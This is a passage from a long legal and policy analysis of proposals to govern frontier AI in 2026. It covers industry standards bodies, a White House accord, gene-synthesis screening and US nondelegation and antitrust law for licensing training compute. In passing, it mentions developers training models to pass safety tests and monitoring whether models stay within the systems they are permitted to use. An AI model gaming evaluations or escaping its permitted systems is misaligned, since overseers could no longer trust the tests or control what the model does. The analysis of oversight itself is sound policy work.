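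The checks would be light at first. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an outside auditor would review once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had done the proper tests. Auditors would examine the models themselves only after the FARO had adopted standards for judging them. A company could respond to criticism and plan corrections before an audit report became final, and the report would go confidentially to the FARO.

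Google's best argument is that this arrangement lets regulation start before anyone knows what a safe model looks like. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises even if nobody yet knows whether those promises were good enough. But a company can make compliance easy by writing an undemanding framework. Google also doesn't specify penalties, though it calls the rules of comparable bodies binding.

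Google would accept 10^26 FLOP as an initial threshold for membership but wants to replace it promptly with a test of what models can do. That change would make a licence on training compute worse, because nobody can test Fenwick's model before it is trained. Google is also one of the largest compute providers, and its proposal gives them no duties under the FARO.

### Hassabis's slowdown and the Treasury plan

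In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar body with one extra power in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The standards body would have federal oversight and mostly industry funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and open-source developers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

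If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. This power comes closer to control over training than any other in the industry plans of 2026. Hassabis does not explain what the developers would slow down, who would decide, or what would happen to one that refused.

Compute would be an obvious thing to limit. Suppose the body announced that for six months no member could use more than 10^27 FLOP to train a model. Members could check one another's compliance by comparing chip counts and power use, which would be easier than comparing research. Progress would continue under the ceiling. If training methods became six times as efficient each year, a run at the ceiling at the end of the six months would match a run with about 2.4 times as much compute at the beginning.

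The slowdown would also miss newcomers. Under this plan, the rules apply only to frontier labs, and a developer becomes one once it has a model that scores well enough on the body's tests. Fenwick could rent its 145,000 chips in the middle of a slowdown and overtake the firms that were complying. The body could prevent this only if compute providers had to refuse any run above the ceiling, whoever the customer was. A coordinated slowdown would not last long among competitors if outsiders could ignore it, so it needs some form of input licence.

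Days after the essay appeared, reporters learned that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator similar to FINRA that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reported that the plan would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, while developers wanted something more predictable than the government's interventions that summer. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it, and nobody had settled how to fund the regulator or which tests it would use. The sources were anonymous, so some details may be wrong.

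The federal effort then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李's fuller account in Chinese, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. Nvidia would probably oppose a compute licence even more strongly than a testing scheme, because each refusal could cost it a sale.

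### Private verifiers with a state licence

A government can also license several private regulators and let developers choose among them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed such "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019 and developed the idea in 2023. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum level of some risk, and private regulators would compete to find the cheapest way of achieving them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that performed badly.

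The attraction is that officials only have to check whether a model is safe, without knowing how to make it safe. Thomas objects that for advanced AI, checking takes most of the effort. To find out whether an auditor's results were valid, the government's experts would have to develop and run their own tests, duplicating the auditor's work.

Dean Ball, who with Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the firm instead of the model, offered a voluntary version called private governance in 2025. Developers that joined a government-certified private body would be protected from certain lawsuits. As Thomas describes the scheme, the whole body could lose its certification after a serious lapse by one member, and every member would then lose its protection, so members would want to belong to a strict body. Thomas objects that this pressure works only if the body has enough members to be worth protecting,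 and that the scheme also allows small, specialised bodies.

California's SB 813 took a similar approach. In the version Thomas described in April 2026, when it was still a bill, a state commission would license "independent verification organizations", and a developer that passed their checks would receive some protection from liability. Participation would be voluntary. The commission would set the standards for the verifiers, with no direct role for AI companies. That reduces the risk of capture, but Thomas considers it a weakness because the companies know the most about their own systems.

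A voluntary scheme can't issue an input licence. It rewards careful developers for joining by protecting them from lawsuits, but a licence has to stop careless developers that don't join. Only the regulatory markets proposed by Hadfield and Clark would be compulsory, so any other scheme would have to drop voluntary membership before it could decide Fenwick's application.

Even there, competition would cause trouble. If one verifier found Holt's security too weak, Fenwick could take the same application to another. The law could require verifiers to share their refusals, but they would still depend on applicants for their income. If five verifiers divided ten applications a year, each would have two clients on average, and a verifier that lost Fenwick would lose half its business. Credit-rating agencies had many more customers, but they still had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008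 financial crisis because banks paid for the ratings of the securities they sold.

Competing verifiers would find a fixed limit on total compute even harder to apply, because none of them would know how much the others had already approved. The government would have to keep a central tally, and would then be making the most important decision itself.

Licensed verifiers would be more useful for checking whether licence conditions are met. Every large data centre needs a security inspection, whether or not its customers train models, so there would be enough work to support several inspectors. A single issuer could decide whether to license Fenwick's run and rely on a verifier's report on Holt's locks, networks and staff.

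### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, reporters learned that the body would provisionally be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would have no government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave a launch date of late 2026 or early 2027. The companies do not appear to have launched it yet.

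According to 李, the safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may launch would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Some members thought that CAISI might lack the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add more tests. Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments. The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

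The founders have not announced any penalties, a source of funding or a method of filling the board. Their best argument is that three companies can agree on a format for incident reports without waiting for Congress. A later law could make the format compulsory. Zuckerberg rejects even this much coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products.

Without a statute, an industry body can discipline its own members a little but can do almost nothing about companies that haven't joined. The Standards Authority could refuse to certify Fenwick, but Holt could still rent Fenwick the chips. Google might agree not to supply uncertified developers from its own data centres. But if it made that agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic, three competitors would be deciding together who else could enter their business, and antitrust law would be an immediate obstacle.

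### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 has more signatories but even less institutional structure. Trump signed the one-page document with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory framework.

According to the National Law Review, each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems were fixed. The accord has no penalties, no supervising agency, and no rules on who counts as an independent auditor, so a company can choose and pay its own. Companies also don't have to publish what the auditor finds.

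A White House task force follows the companies' progress. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, and it adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports. On 3 December it met representatives of the companies, and they agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

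- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for monitoring whether its models stay within the systems they have permission to use.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have the board committee meet to review its compliance.

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls those auditors will examine. This order may only reflect a hurry to begin, but it also gives each company a chance to write its standards around what its auditor has already seen.

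Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and Google, one of the largest compute providers, both signed the accord. But their promises concern their own models, and neither company agreed to refuse chips or computing time to anyone. Such a commitment would have been far more relevant to training compute than anything in the accord's four layers, though it would have required a way to decide which customers to refuse.

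### How gene synthesis firms screen their customers

Suppliers of synthetic DNA already have such a method. A laboratory can order a gene by sending its sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and posts it. Someone could try to order parts of a lethal virus the same way. In 2009 a group of suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to prevent this, and its members follow a common procedure:

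1. The supplier compares the sequence with a shared database of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. It verifies who the customer is and checks the name against official sanctions lists.
3. If the sequence looks dangerous, a specialist reviews the order and asks the customer to show a legitimate use for it.
4. The supplier ships the order or refuses it, keeps the records for years, and can report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

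Each supplier decides on its own orders and pays for its own screening. The consortium has no government supervisor. It does not vote on individual customers, so a supplier never needs a rival's permission to make a sale. It also does not ration anything. A university that orders ten genes leaves no fewer for anyone else, and members have little to gain from refusing an honest customer.

The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, which leaves a fair number of suppliers that have made no commitments. A customer refused by every member can try one of them, or buy a benchtop machine and make short pieces of DNA in the laboratory. Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In a test described in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the fragments.

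A supplier that screens also has higher costs than one that doesn't. The US government tried to offset this in 2024 by telling federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy. Thomas suggests that the government similarly buy AI models only from developers that follow approved standards. This could influence a developer that wanted federal contracts, but probably not one that planned to use its model in secret.

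Compute providers could copy the second step almost unchanged. Holt could verify who owns Fenwick and whether any owner is on a sanctions list. The first step has no equivalent for compute. It works for DNA because each order spells out the sequence to be made, which a computer can compare with a list of dangerous ones. An order for 145,000 chips looks the same whether Fenwick plans to train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Holt would need Fenwick's forecast, safety case and test results to tell the difference, but it lacks the staff to judge them and has no commercial reason to turn down a $696 million contract.

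The gap in coverage would also be more serious for compute than for gene synthesis. The 20 percent of gene synthesis outside the consortium matters a great deal, because a small supplier can make a dangerous gene as easily as a large one can. Compute has an advantage here, since few providers could supply 145,000 chips at once. But the largest developers own their chips, so they would be screening themselves.

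### What each plan would control

| Plan or body | What it gates | Who decides | Who supervises | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency proposed by Amodei and Anthropic | Model, at release | A federal agency | The agency is part of the government | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Australian regulator | Firm, through safety duties | A new regulator | The regulator is part of the government | Announced in November 2026, no draft law |
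| Sanders–Casar bill | Training and release | A new federal department | The department is part of the government | In committee |
| Thomas's SRO | Model, before use | The SRO | An agency built on CAISI | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Google's FARO | Model, at release | The FARO, using audits | Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Hassabis's standards body | Model, at release, and possibly the pace of development | The standards body | The federal government | Proposed in July 2026 |
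| Bessent's plan | Model, with details unsettled | A regulator similar to FINRA | The SEC | Under review in July 2026, federal effort since stalled |
| Regulatory markets | Model or firm | A private regulator chosen by the developer | The government, which licenses the regulators | Academic proposal |
| Private governance | Protection from lawsuits | A certified private body | The government, which certifies the bodies | Academic proposal |
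| SB 813 | Protection from lawsuits | A licensed verifier | A state commission | Still a bill in April 2026 |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Nothing yet | Its founders | Nobody | Launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| White House accord | Nothing | Each company | Nobody, though a task force holds meetings | Signed, with dates up to 31 January 2027 |
| Gene synthesis consortium | DNA orders | Each supplier | Nobody | In operation since 2009 |

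None of these plans would let an industry body license training compute. The Sanders–Casar bill would license training, but through a government department. The gene synthesis consortium controls a different input, synthetic DNA. Sam Altman has suggested controlling access to frontier models and markets, according to Axios. Under his proposal, an international forum led by the United States would certify countries and companies, and those that failed to comply could lose that access.

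### Adding a compute licence

Amodei's agency would require the least new legislation. Congress would have to extend the agency's authority from the release of a model back to the start of training, and forbid compute providers from supplying a large training run without the agency's permission. Developers that own their chips would need the same permission to use them for a large run.

The supervised SROs would also need those two prohibitions, along with the power to take applications from non-members, receive providers' billing records and suspend a run in progress. Thomas's design already has some of this, since his body would examine training and his compute providers would collect the money. Google's FARO would have to keep its compute threshold instead of replacing it. Hassabis's body would have to define a frontier developer by what it plans to train rather than by how well its last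 model scored.

Congress could also have the industry body write the technical standards, review applications and recommend a decision, and leave the supervisor to issue or refuse the licence. The American cotton code of 1933 handled applications for new spindles this way. With 5 to 20 applications a year, the extra step would add little work, and the supervisor would have to explain each refusal as its own decision. But the arrangement protects an outsider only if the supervisor has engineers who can tell when the industry body is wrong. Ten good engineers would cost $10 million a year at Thomas's rate of pay, which is less than Fenwick would lose if a mistaken suspension left its chips idle for two days.

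## Giving the body powers that survive in court

If an industry body refuses Fenwick's application, Fenwick will probably sue, and it has two good arguments. It can argue that Congress had no right to give a private body the power to refuse, and that the firms behind the body are its competitors and broke antitrust law by jointly denying it its 145,000 chips. The statute has to address both, because a clause that defeats the constitutional argument may not help against the antitrust one.

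### Poultry, coal and telephone bills

The constitutional argument rests on the private nondelegation doctrine. The government can take advice and help from private parties, but it "may not confer unsupervised governmental authority" on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). Voters can't remove the board of a trade association the way they can remove a president who makes bad rules.

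In 1935 the Schechter brothers, who ran kosher slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, appealed to the Supreme Court against their federal convictions for breaking the local poultry code, in part by selling an unfit chicken. The trade had proposed the code and President Roosevelt had approved it, under the same Act as the cotton code's limits on machine hours. The government argued that the expertise of trade groups made up for the Act's vagueness. The Court called letting trade groups make law "utterly inconsistent" with the Constitution.

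But the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025), a federal appeals decision on horse racing, gives a simpler reason why the codes were struck down. Roosevelt could accept or reject any proposal, so he was the one making law, and Congress had given him almost no standard to follow. A statute that only told a supervisor to license "safe" training would invite the same objection. Courts have rarely struck down a federal law on this ground since 1935, so a fairly general list of dangers and grounds for refusal would probably be enough.

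*Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) is a greater threat to an industry body. Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal agree on maximum working hours with the representatives of more than half their miners. The agreement bound every other mine that had accepted the industry's code, and mines that refused the code paid a heavy tax. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the people setting the rule had interests opposed to those of the firms that had to obey it. An AI body might give developers votes in proportion to their compute, and four developers with 70 percent of the total might vote for a ceiling on everyone's training runs. Even if all four sincerely believed in the ceiling, it would have the same defect if no official could overrule them.

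Congress corrected the coal law in 1937. Boards of producers still proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them. In *Sunshine Anthracite v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because the commission set the prices and the producers only helped. An industry body may therefore do much of the work, including drafting rules and assessing applications, provided that an agency makes the final decisions.

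The Court applied the same reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a federal fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers. A private company forecasts how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the forecast to set how much the telephone companies pay. The commission appoints the private company's board, approves its budget and can revise any forecast before it takes effect. The private company was "just doing arithmetic", so the Court saw no unlawful delegation.

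That ruling would comfortably protect a body that checked Fenwick's FLOP calculation. It would give less protection to one that decides whether Holt's security is good enough, since that takes judgement. The body would be safer if it only recommended an answer and the supervisor decided.

### Horse racing's private regulator

Congress has already tried to set up a new supervised SRO, and litigation over it has lasted six years. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 recognised a private, nonprofit Authority that writes and enforces rules on doping and track safety for thoroughbred racing, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Owners, trainers and jockeys must register with the Authority and accept its rules to take part.

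Under the original Act, the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the Act, even one it thought was bad. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it couldn't question the Authority's choice. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, copying the securities law behind FINRA. All three appeals courts that have examined the amended Act accept its rulemaking provisions, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

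They disagree about enforcement. The Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (June 2026) struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. The Authority could investigate, search, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC. The FTC could reverse a penalty later, but the judges considered that too late. Someone who settles with the Authority may never reach the FTC. In one case, investigators searched the trailer of a veterinarian who had forgotten to remove two buckets of a substance that had become illegal two weeks earlier. He was fined $5,000 and banned from practice for 14 months, and the FTC declined to review the case.

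The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers six months earlier. It relied on two levels of review, by an administrative judge and then by the FTC, either of which can suspend a penalty during the appeal. Because the challengers attacked the enforcement provisions as a whole, they also had to show that no use of them could be lawful. The judges gave the example of a jockey filmed whipping a horse too often, a case that could be enforced lawfully without a search. This reasoning leaves individual penalties open to challenge. *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions* (Minsky, 2026) reports one such lawsuit from October.

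The two courts also differ on whether the FTC could fix the problem itself by making a rule that the Authority must ask permission before it searches or sues. The Sixth Circuit thought the FTC's rulemaking power gave it enough control over enforcement. The Fifth Circuit held that an agency can't rewrite a division of labour that Congress has enacted. Congress can avoid the dispute by putting the permission requirement in the statute.

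By July 2026 the losing states in the Sixth Circuit case had asked the Supreme Court to hear it, and the Authority planned its own petition. FBT Gibbons reports that the Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold in the meantime. As of early December, the Supreme Court does not appear to have settled the question. A drafter should write for the Fifth Circuit, the stricter court, because a developer with a data centre in Texas could probably sue there.

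The Fifth Circuit compared the FTC's powers with the SEC's, and the SEC's are a useful model for a drafter. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, enforce FINRA's rules, remove FINRA's governors for cause, or withdraw its recognition of FINRA. Only the SEC can take a violator to court. But the judges expressly declined to say whether even FINRA is constitutional. Thomas would also let the supervisor enforce the rules directly against members, because he expects nondelegation problems if only the SRO can enforce them.

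The Authority has also lost a case over its fees, which it originally based partly on prize money. It billed Churchill Downs, which runs the Kentucky Derby, roughly $2 million. In April 2026 a federal district court found the formula "arbitrary and capricious", according to FBT Gibbons, and the Authority now charges by the number of starts. A levy on compute would face the same kind of challenge from Google or Holt, so the body should publish the reasons for its formula before it sends the first bill.

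### Reviewing a refusal before it takes effect

In a preliminary ruling in November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had passed. A FINRA panel had ordered Alpine to stop taking certain fees from its customers. FINRA then accused Alpine of still taking them and sought to expel it through a fast-track hearing, which the court let continue. Expulsion would have taken effect immediately. The SEC could have reversed it months later, but Alpine's customers would already have left.

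Refusing Fenwick a licence is milder than expelling it, because Fenwick keeps its existing business. But a late reversal on appeal would help it little, and letting it train during the appeal would defeat the purpose of the licence.

Congress can avoid this difficulty by banning large training runs without a license in the statute itself. Fenwick then has to wait because of an Act of Congress, whatever the industry body thinks of its application. If the body can only recommend a refusal, the refusal has no legal effect until a public official adopts it.

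Stopping a run that has already begun is harder. When the body suspended Fenwick on day 50, a private organisation immediately shut down a lawful business. Congress could make such an order lapse after 72 hours unless the supervisor confirmed it, which would limit the cost of a mistake to about $21 million in idle chips. The Fifth Circuit might still strike down that arrangement. It would be safer to have an official on call day and night who can sign the order herself after hearing from the body's engineers.

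### Who may sit on the board

Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, raises a different constitutional objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. The Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and it lets Congress give the choice of lesser ones to the president, the courts or the heads of departments. Nobody appoints FINRA's governors or examiners this way, though they write rules and enforce federal law. Morgan concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that Congress therefore can't copy it for AI. His foundation made the same argument about FINRA in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

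Thomas's design, published a week before Morgan's article, addresses private nondelegation by having the supervisor approve every rule and hear appeals, but he doesn't discuss the Appointments Clause. The best answer to Morgan so far comes from the Fifth Circuit, which rejected an Appointments Clause challenge to the horse racing Authority. The court applied the test from *Lebron v. Amtrak* (1995), which treats a corporation as part of the government if the government creates it by a special law, for governmental purposes, and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Authority did not meet this test because its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before the Act passed, and the government has no part in choosing its board. Only the Supreme Court could replace this test with the one Morgan wants.

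Letting the supervisor appoint most of the board would help against a nondelegation claim, as it did for the telephone fund. But under this test, it might also turn the body into a government agency whose governors need a formal appointment. It is safer for Congress to give the supervisor control over the body's decisions than over who sits on its board. Thomas's board mostly fits this approach, because the sitting governors choose new independent members and the supervisor can only veto their choices. His suggestion that the statute might name the first independent governors is a little riskier, though a single round of appointments isn't permanent control.

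The horse racing challengers also claimed that the Act denied them due process by letting competitors regulate them. They lost because the Act bars board members from having a financial interest in the horses it covers, and the challengers had no evidence of self-dealing. An AI body with elected industry governors couldn't use that defence if those governors voted on a rival's application. Fenwick's case should go to people who neither work for nor own shares in a developer or compute provider.

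### A supervisor the president can dismiss

All this supervision gives more power to the White House. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect the heads of agencies with executive power from dismissal (Sidley, *The End of the Independent Agency*, 2026). Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, the same agency that supervises horse racing. The Court ruled against his dismissal of a Federal Reserve official that day, but only because she had no chance to argue her case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

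Thomas's board, whose members the president can't remove, would protect the people who draft the rules and assess the applications, but not the rules and decisions they produce. A president who wanted to stop Fenwick, or to help a friendlier developer, could tell the supervisor how to use the powers that nondelegation law requires it to have.

Thomas suggests limiting the supervisor's changes to subjects on the SRO's statutory list and requiring public comment, written reasons and court review. Such limits are sensible, but Congress could easily make them too tight and recreate the defect of the 2020 horse racing law. Texas argued that the amended law still had this defect because it listed the purposes for which the FTC could change a rule. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, noting that the list ended with anything "in furtherance of the purposes" of the Act. An AI statute could use a similar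 catch-all and require written reasons for every change. Those reasons would make political interference easier to expose in court, but would not prevent it.

### When rivals agree to train less

*Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, calls antitrust the central legal limit on industry self-regulation of AI. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and agreements among competitors to produce less are among the clearest violations. Suppose three developers each plan a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and agree to stop at 10^26. At $2 per chip-hour, each saves about $550 million. None loses customers to the other two, because the others' models are no better, but customers get weaker models than competition would have given them. An agreement to use less of an input, such as compute, can therefore restrain trade in much the same way as an agreement to produce less.

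A good motive does not excuse an agreement to limit competition. A society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider that argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and an industry can't exempt itself. Developers who said that competition leads to unsafe models would be making nearly the same argument.

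Refusing to supply an outsider is a second kind of violation. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, without giving him a reason or a hearing. The lines were an input his business needed. Although the exchange was a supervised SRO, it lost the antitrust case because the SEC had no power to review that decision. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to rent chips only to developers their own body had certified, Fenwick would be in Silver's position.

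### What counts as active supervision

A state can exempt private firms from federal antitrust law if it meets two conditions, which the Supreme Court set out in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). The state must clearly express its policy of replacing competition, and it must actively supervise what the firms do. California, which let wine producers fix the prices at which wholesalers resold their wine, met the first condition but failed the second because officials enforced the prices without checking whether they were reasonable.

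*North Carolina Dental v. FTC* (2015) applied the second condition to a licensing board that was formally part of the state. Six of its eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. When beauty salons and shopping-mall stalls began to whiten teeth at lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them or their suppliers to stop. The Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates needs active supervision. The supervisor must actually review the substance of a decision, must have the power to veto or change it, and cannot be active in the market.

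Both cases concern an immunity that belongs to the states, so they would apply directly if California licensed training compute through an industry board. Congress can't give a federal body that immunity by supervising it well, but the cases are still the best guide to what supervision judges find convincing. A supervisor that approved 20 recommendations a year without employing any engineers would look a lot like California's wine officials, whose supervision the Supreme Court found inadequate.

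### Writing an exemption

A federal body needs an antitrust exemption in its own statute. Courts have sometimes inferred one from the SEC's close supervision of the stock exchanges, but the Supreme Court declined to do so in *Silver*. A body that refuses rivals a vital input shouldn't rely on courts to infer an exemption.

Thomas proposes that Congress create "an antitrust exception for safety coordination". That wording may suit a body that tests models, but it's too broad for a compute licence, because developers could describe almost any shared limit as safety coordination. The exemption should cover rules that the supervisor has approved, the body's work on individual applications, and meetings that a government official attends. It should exclude agreements on prices, salaries, customers and release dates. Compute providers also need protection when they turn away unlicensed customers,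 as the law would require.

### Section 708 and the medical supplies of 2020

Without a new statute, the president can offer developers a limited exemption under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that helps the government obtain goods for national defence. It works as follows:

1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds a threat to national defence or to preparations for it, and invites companies to draw up a voluntary agreement.
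2. Government officials sponsor the agreement and attend the meetings, which must be on the record.
3. The attorney general consults the chairman of the FTC and must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose.
4. A company that faces an antitrust suit over something it did under the agreement can use the agreement as a defence, but it has to prove that it kept to the terms.

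An agreement can last for up to five years, and the government can renew it.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals were competing for masks, gloves and drugs, while each manufacturer and distributor saw only its own orders. FEMA's agreement let these companies pool information about supply and demand and coordinate deliveries to the places with the worst shortages. FEMA ran the meetings, with antitrust oversight from the Justice Department and the FTC, and limited how much of one another's commercial data competitors could see. The agreement took effect on 17 August 2020, five months after Trump declared a national emergency, which is quick compared with an Act of Congress but slow for an emergency.

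Thomas proposes a similar agreement as a first step, under which developers would form an early version of the SRO and submit testing guidelines to CAISI for approval. This is a reasonable use of section 708. The section might also protect the kind of slowdown Hassabis has suggested, with each developer agreeing to stay below 10^27 FLOP for six months. But the attorney general's finding would be harder to make for a slowdown. The medical agreement helped companies get more supplies to hospitals, whereas a slowdown would have developers produce less, and officials would need to explain why that served national defence.

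A voluntary agreement also cannot create a licence, because it binds only the companies that sign. If every large provider signed and agreed to refuse Fenwick, they might have a defence against its lawsuit, but Fenwick would have had no chance to apply, be heard or appeal. Unlike the hospitals in 2020, which benefited from an agreement that others had made, Fenwick would be harmed by this one.

### The waiver dispute of 2026

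The FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, whom the attorney general would have to consult, has already expressed doubts publicly. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down and said the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". On 15 September Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. He did not name Anthropic, and said he was giving his personal opinion.

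Some of Amodei's competitors didn't see the need for a waiver either. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could discuss safety without one. Antitrust experts pointed out that the authorities already allow companies to share cybersecurity information. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

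By October the request had grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Lehane is probably right about talking, and a waiver for conversations would add little more than reassurance. But if the companies agree not to train above 10^27 FLOP, they have limited output, and existing law gives them much less protection. Amodei's narrow waiver would therefore not be enough for the coordinated slowdown the companies later sought, and the broad waiver is open to Ferguson's objection.

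That objection applies even more strongly to a compute licence, which would be a barrier to entry by design. In August Ferguson had said his main competition worry in AI was the supply of inputs such as chips and power, including the risk that companies could buy control of a chokepoint, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An industry body that decided alone who could train AI models would have that kind of control. The objection is much weaker if a public official makes each decision and no competitor votes on it.

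### Scrap metal and the European Union

The EU has its own limit on delegation. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community let two private bodies run a levy scheme for scrap iron, an input to steelmaking. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won in 1958. The European Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, not broad discretion, and only if it could strictly review how the private bodies used them. The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014, when it let an EU agency restrict short selling under detailed conditions, but that agency was public. Under these rulings a private body could probably count chips and inspect data centres for the European Commission, but the Commission would have to judge for itself whether a training run was too dangerous.

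### Clauses for a compute licensing statute

The American cases support the following clauses, though not all with equal force.

| Clause | Case behind it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The statute forbids large unlicensed runs and lists the dangers and the grounds for refusal | *Schechter* (1935) | Supreme Court, though a general standard usually passes |
| No rule takes effect until the supervisor approves it | *Sunshine Anthracite* (1940) | Supreme Court |
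| The supervisor may change, add or remove any rule, including for reasons of policy | Horse racing litigation (2022–2026) | Three appeals courts accept a law with this power |
| The body recommends and the supervisor grants or refuses each licence | *Consumers' Research* (2025) | The safest design, though the Court did not require it for every private body |
| No revocation or suspension takes effect before the supervisor reviews it | *Alpine v. FINRA* (2024) | Preliminary ruling on expulsion by one appeals court |
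| The supervisor approves searches, subpoenas and lawsuits in advance, and can enforce the rules itself | *Horsemen's v. Black* (2026) | The Fifth Circuit and the Sixth Circuit disagree |
| Nobody with a stake in a developer or compute provider decides an application | *Carter Coal* (1936) | Supreme Court on self-interested regulators; the exact rule is a precaution |
| The government does not appoint most of the board | *Lebron* (1995) | Supreme Court test, which Morgan would replace |
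| The body publishes its reasons for the levy formula | Churchill Downs ruling (2026) | One district court |
| An express antitrust exemption covers approved rules and licensing work, and nothing else | *Professional Engineers* (1978) | Supreme Court: safety is no defence without one |
| Every applicant gets written reasons and a hearing | *Silver* (1963) | Supreme Court, on an exchange without an exemption for the decision |
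| The supervisor employs its own engineers and reviews the substance of each recommendation | *Midcal* (1980) and *North Carolina Dental* (2015) | Active review is binding for state schemes and a model for a federal one |

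## Dividing a limited input among competing applicants

Once the law caps total training compute, even a careful applicant may go short. Suppose the supervisor allows 3 × 10^27 FLOP of licensed training next year, and four developers have passed every safety check:

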